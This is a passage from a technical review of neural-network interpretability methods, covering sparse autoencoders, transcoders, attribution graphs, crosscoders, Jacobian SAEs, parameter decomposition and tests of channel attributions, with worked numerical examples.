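Before changing the training, Brzozowski and Chung measured the dot product in existing SAEs for three language models. In each, many latents had values near 1, and a second group, which Brzozowski and Chung suspect are training artefacts, had values near 0. In an SAE for an MLP of a small Pythia model, latents with a higher dot product were more likely to have a close match in a second, larger SAE (a correlation of 0.65). The correlation with automatic interpretability scores was only 0.32, so the dot product accounts for about a tenth of the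 variation in those scores. It is a rough sign that a latent is worth looking at.

They then trained SAEs with 4,096 to about 65,000 latents on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. With ReLU encoders, aligned training improved reconstruction at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tried. About 20% of the latents in the standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents were dead, meaning they never became active on any input, and aligned training reduced this to nearly zero. Both improvements held up when they trained on ten times as much text, 500 million tokens. Weight tying also left fewer dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

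Latents from different seeds also became more similar. The measure is the average similarity between each latent's write direction in one SAE and the closest write direction in the other, regardless of whether the matched latents fire on the same inputs. Dead latents may account for part of the gain, because a latent that never fires learns little and will seldom have a good match. Brzozowski and Chung argue that the gain isn't just an effect of the starting weights. Their better evidence is that the gap between the two kinds of SAE keeps widening during training. They also cite the fact that the gap opens early, but an effect of the starting weights would appear early too.

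One of their tests comes closer to measuring whether latents separate concepts. They train a classifier to predict, say, a person's profession from the latents, using data in which profession and gender are correlated. Then they switch off the latents that represent gender and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. On Pythia, aligned training did better at all sparsity levels. On Gemma, standard SAEs did slightly better with up to about 110 active latents, and aligned SAEs did better above that, by a growing margin. The paper explains these results by saying that alignment helps more when an SAE has to be selective, but the Gemma result suggests the opposite, since an SAE with more active latents is less selective.

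None of these tests examines individual channels. A latent can have a dot product of 1, recur across seeds and help rebuild the activation even if its largest read weights are on channels it doesn't write to. Aligned training helps channel attribution mainly by producing fewer dead latents and more stable write directions. Finding which channels carry a concept still requires separate evidence.

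## Concepts that read in one part of the network and write in another

Losses that pull a latent's write weights towards its read weights make sense only if the latent reconstructs the activation it reads. Researchers have also built descriptions whose latents read in one place and write in another, to describe a step of the network's computation. In these designs, a latent with different read and write weights may be correct, and forcing the two to match would make it wrong.

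### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide, sparse imitation of an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed the design for language models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). The encoder reads the MLP's input $x$, and the decoder predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{loss} = \|W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} - \mathrm{MLP}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

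The only difference from an ordinary SAE is the target, which changes what the write weights mean. They now show how much the MLP adds to each channel when the latent is active, instead of where the concept was in the input.

Suppose an MLP with two channels copies the first channel into the second, turning $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(0, x_1)$ whenever $x_1$ is positive. One latent with read weights (1, 0) and write weights (0, 1) reproduces this exactly. For the input (3, 0), the latent has the value 3 and writes (0, 3). If its write weights were (1, 0), matching its read weights, it would write (3, 0) and the squared error would be 18, twice the error from writing nothing. The KL term in *Concept-SAE* would penalise the correct weights by 0.46 nats, and aligned training would rule them out because the dot product of the read and write weights is 0, not 1.

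The write weights can omit channels that carry the concept afterwards. The block adds the MLP's output to the stream, which becomes (3, 3). Both channels now carry the concept, but the write weights include only the second, because the MLP wrote only there.

Ordinary SAEs placed before and after an MLP don't give a general account of how the MLP connects their latents. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who finds that, on one input, a latent for Polish surnames before the MLP helps activate a latent after it. On other inputs, the Polish-surname latent might fire without the later one. A transcoder represents the connection with fixed weights, which apply to every input.

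### Attribution graphs

These weights also show how one transcoder latent affects another in a later layer. If latent $i$ has the value $z_i$ and write weights $d_i$, and a later latent $j$ has read weights $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ before the ReLU is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) calls the dot product the general connection and $z_i$ the input-specific part. If the latent above has the value 3 and a later latent has read weights (0.5, 2), the connection is 2 and the contribution is 6. The later latent's read weight of 0.5 on channel 1 adds nothing because the first latent doesn't write to that channel. The dot product is a sum over channels, so each connection can also be attributed to individual channels.

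This simple product covers only paths that avoid attention, because the effect of attention depends on the prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], therefore freezes attention at its values for one prompt, so the resulting graph describes only that prompt.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the input of one MLP but helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. It has separate write weights for each of them:

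$$\hat y^{(\ell)} = \sum_{m \le \ell} W_{dec}^{(m \to \ell)}\, z^{(m)}$$

Here $z^{(m)}$ is the code at layer $m$ and $\hat y^{(\ell)}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$, with biases omitted. A latent in layer 3 of an 18-layer model has one list of read weights and 16 lists of write weights, so we have to specify a layer before we can say which channels the concept writes to.

Ameisen and colleagues use this replacement to build an attribution graph for each prompt. According to the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, a software library for the method, the graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the scores of possible output tokens and the errors (whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce), and its edges are the direct effects between nodes. Attention and normalisation are held fixed at their values for the prompt, so each latent's direct effect on another is a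 sum of products like the one above.

The extra write weights also let a cross-layer transcoder skip steps that the network takes. Suppose the first MLP turns concept A into concept B, and the second turns B into C. Per-layer transcoders need two active latents, one for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single latent that reads A, writes B into the first output and writes C into the second. It rebuilds both outputs exactly with half as many active latents, which lowers the sparsity penalty. But its graph has an arrow straight from A to C, which wrongly implies that removing B would leave C unchanged.

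The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows this kind of rewriting in a small logical model whose true circuit is known. It also gives preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can imply very different circuits for the same behaviour in a real language model.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a more general limitation, which is that an attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them. The graph alone is therefore not enough to compute the model's output. Graphs built from gradients can also underestimate an influence, for instance when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token.

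### Attribution graphs are decided at the margin

A graph is most useful if it predicts what will happen when someone switches a latent off. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this for TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with one SAE at a given layer and another at the next. The graph's entry for an upstream latent $i$ and a downstream latent $j$ is the derivative of $j$'s score with respect to $i$'s value. In matrix form,

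$$W = E\,J\,D$$

where $D$ contains the upstream write weights, $E$ the downstream read weights and $J$ the derivatives of the block between them.

A latent's score is its value before the TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest. The usual graph predicts how the scores will change while holding the set of active latents fixed. Suppose $k = 2$ and three latents have scores of 1.00, 0.52 and 0.50, so the code is (1.00, 0.52, 0). If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.05, the usual graph predicts the code (1.00, 0.47, 0). But the third latent now has the second-highest score, so it replaces the second latent and the code becomes (1.00, 0, 0.50). A latent's margin, in Li's terminology, is how far its score must move to cause such a switch.

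Li examined five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia language models and trained eight more pairs, six of them from different seeds. Switching off one upstream latent changed which downstream latents were active in 74% to 89% of cases on the public pairs and in 92% on Li's own. When this happened, the latents that became active or inactive accounted for at least about three quarters of the squared change in the code.

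Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores, then reapplies the TopK rule. Error is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. The median error fell from 0.739 with the usual graph to 0.121 with the margin graph on the main public pair, and from 0.842 to 0.050 on Li's own pairs. The problem depends heavily on the TopK rule. On a public pair of ReLU SAEs, whose latents fade out gradually, the usual graph had an error of only 0.075. It also did well on TopK pairs when Li lowered the upstream latent's value by just 10%.

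The margin graph describes the SAE better than the usual graph does, but it was worse at predicting the model's behavior. Li used both graphs to predict how switching off a latent would change the model's preference for the correct verb form in subject-verb agreement. The margin graph had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The latents that switch on and off write a larger change than occurs in the activation, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess. Much of the switching between latents is therefore part of the SAE's description, with no change of the same size in the network.

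The margin also affects comparisons between seeds. Li expressed one seed's graph as sparse combinations of another seed's latents. This recovered 85% of the graph when all the second seed's latents were available, but 47% when only its active latents were. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. So two graphs can look different because the same connection runs through a latent that is barely active in one and barely inactive in the other.

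Running the block again is faster than using the margin graph if the aim is only to find out what one intervention does to the code. Li timed both methods on a graphics processor for 48 interventions at one position. Running the block again for all 48 took 2.93 milliseconds, while the margin graph took 10.3.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder describes several activations with one shared code. The activations may come from different layers of a network or from two versions of it, such as a base language model and the chat model that developers made from it by further training. Each latent has one value per input but separate write weights for each model:

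$$\hat h^{base} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \hat h^{chat} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

The lengths of these write vectors offer an obvious way to attribute a concept to a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examine the standard score:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{chat}\| - \|d_j^{base}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{chat}\|, \|d_j^{base}\|)}\right)$$

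The score is 1 if the latent writes only to the chat model, 0 if it writes only to the base model, and 0.5 if its two write vectors are equally long. Latents that score above 0.9 count as "chat-only". Earlier work interpreted these latents as concepts the model learned in chat training.

Minder and colleagues found that the training loss can produce a score of 1 for a concept that both models have. The L1 crosscoder's penalty on $f_j(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{chat}\|)$ causes two kinds of error.

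They call the first one "complete shrinkage." Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat activation and 0.3 to the base activation. Its true score is 0.85, which is below the chat-only threshold. With a latent value of 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.6, the loss for a write vector of length $d$ is $(a - d)^2 + 0.6d$, where $a$ is the true contribution. This loss is lowest when $d$ is 0.7 for the chat model and exactly 0 for the base model. The score becomes 1, and the concept's contribution to the base model ends up in the reconstruction error.

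The second is latent decoupling, in which other latents represent the concept in the base model. If a concept is equally strong in both models, one shared latent with two write vectors of length 1 has an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together also have a total penalty of 2, so the L1 penalty doesn't favor the shared latent, even though the separate ones make it look as if the models don't share the concept. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in a trained crosscoder, whose write directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

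Their test, called latent scaling, ignores the learned base weights. It takes a latent's contribution to the chat model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base activations:

$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{chat} - h^{base}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Doing the same for the chat activations gives $\beta_j^{chat}$, and the ratio of the two measures how strongly the concept occurs in the base model compared with the chat model. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.43 / 1.43 = 0.3, which is the true proportion. To distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, the test fits the latent separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error. A high ratio for the reconstruction suggests decoupling, and a high ratio for the error suggests shrinkage.

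The researchers trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, both with an average of 100 active latents. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer, but most of them were genuine. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of write vectors, so it doesn't shrink them to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, and one shared latent uses less of that limit than two separate ones.

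They then checked whether the scores identify latents that matter for behaviour. Using the same number of latents from each crosscoder, they added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the output was from the real chat model's output. For BatchTopK, the half of the latents with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, while the half with the lowest closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the high-scoring half did no better than the low-scoring half. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the results were nearly as good as with BatchTopK.

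With all the latents, the two crosscoders closed almost exactly the same share of the gap, 78% over those first tokens and 59% over whole responses. So the L1 crosscoder had captured as much of the difference between the models as the other, but anyone going by the lengths of its write vectors would attribute that difference to the wrong latents. The same mechanism could mislead anyone who lists a concept's channels in an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on its write weights, as in *Concept-SAE*. A write weight of zero may mean that the concept isn't in the channel or that its contribution there was too small to outweigh the penalty.

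Even with BatchTopK, the two models share one code, so a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an older concept that now responds to different inputs.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Transcoders describe an MLP with latents of their own. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, keep ordinary SAEs on both sides of the MLP and train them so that each output concept depends on few input concepts. The method works like this:

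1. A TopK SAE turns the MLP's input $x$ into a code $s_x$ with $k$ active latents. A second TopK SAE does the same for the output $y$, giving $s_y$.
2. To connect the codes, the first decoder rebuilds the input from $s_x$, the MLP processes the result, and the second encoder turns the MLP's output into a code.
3. The derivative of each output latent with respect to each input latent, $J_{ij} = \partial s_{y,i} / \partial s_{x,j}$, measures how strongly the two are connected for that token. The table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian.
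4. Training minimises both reconstruction errors and the sum of the absolute derivatives:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat x) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

MSE is the mean squared error. With about 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries for every token. But only $k$ latents are active on each side, so at most $k^2$ entries can be nonzero. With $k = 32$, that limit is 1,024, which makes the calculation practical. Dividing by $k^2$ turns the penalty into an average over those entries. Training a pair of these SAEs took about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

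In the MLP that turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(0, x_1)$, an output latent that reads (0, 1) has a derivative of 1 with respect to an input latent that writes (1, 0), and 0 with respect to one that writes (0, 1). The connection between two concepts therefore depends on the first SAE's write weights, the MLP, and the second SAE's read weights. As with the L1 penalties on latent values and weights, rescaling a latent could lower this penalty without removing a connection, so the scale has to stay fixed.

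On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, Jacobian SAEs had far fewer large derivatives than ordinary SAEs. At a well-chosen $\lambda$ (about 0.5 for the largest model), they reconstructed the activations only slightly worse, and their latents scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests. When $\lambda$ was too high, almost all the damage was to the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues do not determine why.

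They also ran the method on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The Jacobians were sparser in the trained network, and adding the penalty made a bigger difference there. Some of the sparse connections must therefore reflect what the network learned, though the control can't show that any particular connection is right. The control is useful because, in earlier work they cite, ordinary SAEs got roughly equal interpretability scores on trained and random transformers.

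A derivative describes only small changes, so the researchers also tested a large one. They subtracted 1 from the value of an input latent (the median value was 2.5) and compared the change in an output latent with the size of the derivative. The two agreed almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. The connections between concepts seem to be mostly linear, at least between latents that are already active. This is consistent with Li's result, where a large part of the error came from latents that were inactive before the intervention.

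Jacobian SAEs have so far handled only one MLP at a time, and only the older GPT-2 type. Weight-sparse transformers also have sparse connections, but they require training the network differently. A Jacobian SAE is instead used to find concepts in which an existing network's computation appears sparse, without changing the network.

### Splitting the weights into pieces that read and write

Parameter decomposition describes the network's weights directly. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called rank-one matrices:

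$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Given an input $x$, piece $c$ computes the dot product $v_c \cdot x$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. So $v_c$ contains the piece's read weights and $u_c$ its write weights. In many matrices, the two can't match because the input and output have different sizes. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the first matrix of each MLP takes in 768 residual channels and produces 3,072 neuron values. Each piece of that matrix therefore has 768 read weights and 3,072 write weights.

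Any matrix can be split into a sum of pieces in many ways. For instance, the matrix that leaves two channels unchanged is the sum of a piece that reads and writes (1, 0) and a piece that reads and writes (0, 1). It is also the sum of a piece that reads and writes (0.71, 0.71) and a piece that reads and writes (0.71, −0.71). Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra method, gives pieces whose read vectors are at right angles to each other and whose write vectors are also at right angles to each other. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that this can't identify mechanisms in superposition, which overlap. Its method looks for components that add up to the original network, with only a few needed for each input, but every component was as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation required by using rank-one pieces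 of single matrices, and it trained a second network to predict which pieces are needed for each input.

Bushnaq and colleagues scaled this up to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. For every token, the second network gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a number $m$ between $g$ and 1, so a piece with $g = 1$ must stay fully on, while one with $g = 0$ can take any value from off to fully on. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every combination of $m$ values. To enforce this, the method tries random combinations and also searches for the ones that change the output most. Further penalties keep the number of important pieces low.

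Testing combinations rules out some false explanations, such as two invented pieces, $uv^\top$ and $-uv^\top$, that cancel each other. Switching both off leaves the output unchanged, so they would pass a simpler test, but switching off only one changes the output. Testing combinations also seems to prevent the splitting of broad concepts that occurs in larger SAEs and transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder latents in use rose almost in proportion to the dictionary size.

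The main decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were important for each token. Its faithfulness depends on the test. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all pieces on and 2.84 with random settings for the unimportant ones, a level the original model had already reached after 27% of its training. The most damaging settings found by a 20-step search moved the output by 0.83 nats, and those found by a 320-step search moved it by 40. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are therefore very important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, but they can't say how much would be enough.

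Because a piece's read and write weights are separate, researchers can change one and keep the other. They took a piece that was active at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley, and replaced its write weights with the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A small conventional update to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, achieved this with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they chose the task because it suited their method. Still, the edit confirms that this piece's read weights detect the start of an emoticon even when the piece writes something different.

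*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) combines parameter decomposition with an SAE. Each SAE latent represents a concept in the residual stream and also switches one piece of a weight matrix on or off. The active pieces must reproduce the matrix's output. Every piece therefore has two sets of read weights. The SAE's encoder weights determine when the piece is active, and $v_c$ determines how strongly it then writes. The two sets can point to different channels, so anyone reporting an attribution has to specify which set it uses. In a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues treat as a special case, one set of weights determines both when a piece is active and how strongly it writes.

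They compared the methods on one weight matrix from each of three language models. They gave a language model four examples on which a piece was active and one on which it wasn't, and had it pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On Gemma 2 2B, the picks were right for 62% of their pieces and 20% of those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. On Qwen3-8B, the figures were 57% and 22%, and a transcoder reached 60%. Removing selected pieces from the Qwen matrix also targeted a chosen concept 6.7 times as well as removing random pieces, while the ratio for the older method was 0.9.

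These results suggest that Bushnaq and colleagues' method doesn't yet work well on larger models, at least when others apply it to a single matrix. But Cao and colleagues dropped the losses that make the pieces add up to the original weights and let unimportant pieces be on or off in any combination. They dropped them because the losses had mixed or negative effects on their scores, which mostly measure whether pieces are interpretable and easy to target. The losses were meant to keep the decomposition faithful to the network, which the scores mostly don't measure.

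## How attributions are tested

Tests of channel attributions can also fail to measure what they are meant to. For example, a test might be meant to check the claim that a face classifier carries "beard" in channels 12, 40 and 97. If the test would give the same result with three other channels listed instead, it can't support the original list, though it may still reveal something about the concept or the classifier.

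### Testing concepts, places and layers

*Concept-SAE* reports experiments on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The classifiers label celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset as male or female and sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

One experiment tests whether the concepts are localised to the correct part of the image. The CelebA concepts all describe the face, so the labelled part of the autoencoder should reconstruct the activation more accurately there than in the background. The localisation ratio, which is the squared error in the background divided by that in the face, was between 1.40 and 1.47 at three early layers of ResNet-18, compared with 0.98 to 1.02 for concept embeddings.

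The comparison favours *Concept-SAE*, because its training included masks of each concept's region, while the embeddings were trained only on labels for whether a concept was present. The ratio also rises when the background error grows. A decoder with an error of 0.10 in the face and 0.14 in the background scores 1.4, while one with an error of 0.05 in both scores 1.0, despite having half the error in the face. Because the ratio pools the errors of all channels, it can't show whether the decoder writes "beard" to the right ones.

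Another experiment treats each concept score as a probability and computes its entropy, which is zero for a score of 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5. *Concept-SAE* reports that entropy is higher at every layer when the classifier gets an image wrong, but this holds in 25 of the 26 combinations of dataset, model and layer, with increases of 0.002 to 0.036. The exception is the first ViT layer on ImageNet, where entropy is 0.217 for wrong predictions and 0.225 overall. Higher entropy needn't mean that unclear concepts caused the mistakes, since blur in a photograph can separately cause a wrong prediction and make the concept scores less certain.

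The researchers also attacked the classifiers with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Entropy rose in 24 of the 26 cases but fell in the first two ViT layers they measured on ImageNet, from 0.225 to 0.171 and from 0.210 to 0.170. The researchers attribute the rises to confusion and the falls to false confidence. This may be right, but because the explanation fits both results, it doesn't predict whether an attack will raise or lower entropy.

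A check on irrelevant concepts has a similar weakness. The entropy of their scores was below 0.001 at every layer, but the paper defines irrelevant concepts as those whose scores stay near zero on most images, which already implies low entropy.

In the experiment closest to a causal test, the researchers edit the scores. They raise the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for men whom the classifier labels female, and lower the same scores to 0 for women whom it labels male. The decoder turns the edited scores into a new activation, which replaces the original, and the remaining layers produce a new answer. The paper reports that these edits correct mistakes, and that they work better at deeper layers in the ViT and work well at both shallow and deep layers in ResNet-18.

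Correcting mistakes is easy when there are only two possible answers, because any edit that changes a wrong answer makes it right. Even an activation that made the classifier guess at random would correct about half of the mistakes. The edit also replaces the whole activation with a reconstruction, which could change the answer even if the beard score were left alone. Suppose the male score minus the female score is −0.4 with the original activation, 0.1 with an unedited reconstruction and 0.3 with the edited one. The reconstruction alone then changes the answer from "female" to "male".

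One remedy is to add only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation. Editing an unrelated concept, such as freckles, by the same amount would show whether the effect is specific to beards. But these controls still test the concept as a whole, because the edit changes every channel the decoder writes to.

The last experiment looks for fragile layers by measuring how far FGSM shifts the concept scores at each layer, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The researchers then retrain one layer at a time on clean and attacked images and record how much accuracy on attacked images improves. The rank correlations below, calculated from the published values, show how well the shift and the layer's depth each predict this improvement. The depth column gives absolute values because retraining tended to help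 more in early layers of the ViT but in late layers of ResNet-18.

| Model and dataset | Shift in scores | Depth alone |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, CelebA | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The shift in concept scores predicts the improvement better than depth does in three rows and equally well in the fourth. But each row has only six or seven layers, and random orderings would give a correlation as strong as 0.79 or 0.83 about one time in twenty. In ResNet-18, later layers also have more weights to retrain: a convolutional layer that links 512 channels to 512 others has 64 times as many weights as one that links 64 to 64. It would help to know how well the shift in the raw activations, without any concepts, predicts the same improvements. The result is also about whole layers, not the channels within them.

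### Removing, swapping and editing channels

A direct test would change a chosen set of channels. *Concept-SAE* reports no such test, though its method would allow several. Which one to use depends on what the attribution claims:

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| These channels carry the concept | Their values are the same in photographs that differ only in the concept |
| The network uses the concept through these channels | Changing them affects the answer no more than changing similar channels chosen at random |
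| Few other channels matter | Changing all the other channels has as much effect |

Suppose an attribution links 8 of a layer's 512 channels to "beard". The simplest test is to take photographs of bearded men, replace those 8 channels with their average values, and record how far the male score drops. A drop of 0.9 means little by itself, because replacing any 8 channels with large effects could cause the same drop. A fair comparison uses random sets of 8 channels that roughly match the attributed ones in how much they vary across photographs and how much they affect the classifier's answers on average.

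The attributed channels have an unusually large effect if only 12 of 1,000 matched sets lower the score by 0.9 or more when removed, but if 300 do, the claim that the network uses "beard" through these 8 channels in particular fails. The same 8 channels should also be removed in a test on clean-shaven men. If their male score also drops by 0.9, the channels matter for recognising men but not specifically for beards. In the nearest existing tests, Melander and colleagues removed the channels that their modes picked out, and Cao and colleagues made comparisons with random pieces of a weight matrix.

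A small drop is harder to interpret than a large one because the network may have another copy of the concept, as in the earlier example where either of two channels was enough to produce the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work on language models in which normally inactive backup components take over when researchers remove another component. So a small drop shows that the channels aren't necessary, but they may still carry the concept.

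Swapping values tests whether the channels are enough. The test uses pairs of photographs that differ only in the beard, which image-editing software can produce. The classifier processes the beardless photograph, except that the 8 channels take their values from the bearded one. If the male score rises much more than when matched random channels are swapped, the 8 channels carry something about the beard that later layers use. Swapping the other 504 channels instead tests whether the list is complete.

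Testing a list of read channels by removing them and measuring the change in the concept's own score is circular, because the autoencoder computes the score from those channels. In the two-channel example with read weights (1, −1), channel 2 would pass this test although it contains none of the concept. The test must instead measure the effect on the network's later layers, or use photographs where the concept's presence is known.

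A further test measures how much of an edit's effect comes from the channels with the largest write weights. Raising the beard score from 0 to 1 changes each channel of the reconstruction. One can apply these changes only in the 8 channels with the largest write weights, then only in the other 504. Suppose the full edit raises the male score by 2.0. If the 8 channels alone raise it by 1.7 and the others by 0.2, the 8 channels account for most of the effect. Most of it comes from the other channels if those raise the score by 1.6 and the 8 channels by only 0.3. A comparison with random channels is fair only if they get changes as large as those in the 8 channels, because the decoder may write almost nothing to them.

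Measuring the changes directly also avoids relying only on the decoder's last matrix. *Concept-SAE* has an MLP before that matrix, and if the MLP mixes concepts, editing one concept's score can change channels that have small weights in that concept's row of write weights.

A successful edit shows only that pushing these channels in this direction changes the answer. The channels may never move that way when the network runs without the edit.

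### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues show that activation patching can lead researchers to attribute a concept to the wrong direction. Activation patching copies part of the activation from one input into the network's run on another. To patch along a direction, researchers replace the second activation's component along that direction with the first's. If the output then changes as though the concept had changed, they may infer that the direction carries the concept.

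Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three channels:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Channel 1 contains $x$ but has no effect on the output. Channel 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Only channel 3 carries $x$ from input to output. The table shows what happens when the network runs on $x = 1$ with patches from its run on $x = 5$.

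| Patch | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Channel 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Channels 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The patch along (0.71, 0.71, 0) works as well as the patch on channel 3, although it does not change channel 3. It reads the difference between the inputs from channel 1, where that difference has no effect on the output, and writes part of it to channel 2, where it does. An attribution based on this patch would name channels 1 and 2, neither of which carries the signal. Copying the full values of those two channels leaves the output at 1, which shows that the attribution is wrong.

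Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. They trained a direction in that MLP's neurons so that patching along it would make the model choose the wrong name, using distributed alignment search, a method that uses only the model's answers.

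Patching along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. Patching all the MLP's neurons, which includes that direction, instead strengthened the preference by 8%. The MLP turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations can't affect the output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A similar check on a direction trained in the residual stream reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, where anything above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

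In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that what Makelov et al. call an "illusion" is an ordinary result of how networks spread information across neurons. Activations vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction will usually have a component along some of them.

They apply the GPT-2 check to channel 3 of the three-channel network. The output depends on the activation only through the weights (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) that lies along those weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full change. By this standard, channel 3 is an illusion too, even though it really carries the signal. The same calculation for the misleading direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0), gives an output of 2.6, so it does better on this check than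 the correct direction.

However, the result depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that the remaining part defines, which amounts to rescaling that part to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the apparent illusion larger. But this network has a single output, so what remains of any direction points along the same output weights. The rescaled patch therefore gives 5 for both directions, and the check passes every direction. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the remaining parts can point in different directions, and the small network can't show whether the check works there.

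The two groups also disagree about what counts as an effect. The patch that reduced the preference by 46.7% changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues got about the same figure and regard it as a failure to find relevant structure. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably removes half the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. For an attribution that spreads a concept over several channels, the reduction in preference seems the better measure, provided the original preference isn't tiny.

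Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit one pair without representing anything general. Channel edits can have the same problem, so they need to be tested on photographs that weren't used to choose the channels.

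Swapping whole channels avoids the mistake in the three-channel network but doesn't rule out every mistake of this kind. Wu and colleagues mention the computation $x - x + x$. If three channels each contain $x = 1$ and the output is $h_1 - h_2 + h_3$, swapping the value 5 into channel 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Swapping it into channel 3 instead also gives 5, while swapping it into channels 1 and 2 together leaves the output at 1. The signal could equally well pass through channel 1 or channel 3, and no swap can distinguish the two, so anyone who lists only one of them is making a choice.

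### Planting known links

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by building data from known concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created activations with 100 channels from 3,200 random concept directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its size and sparsity matched the data.

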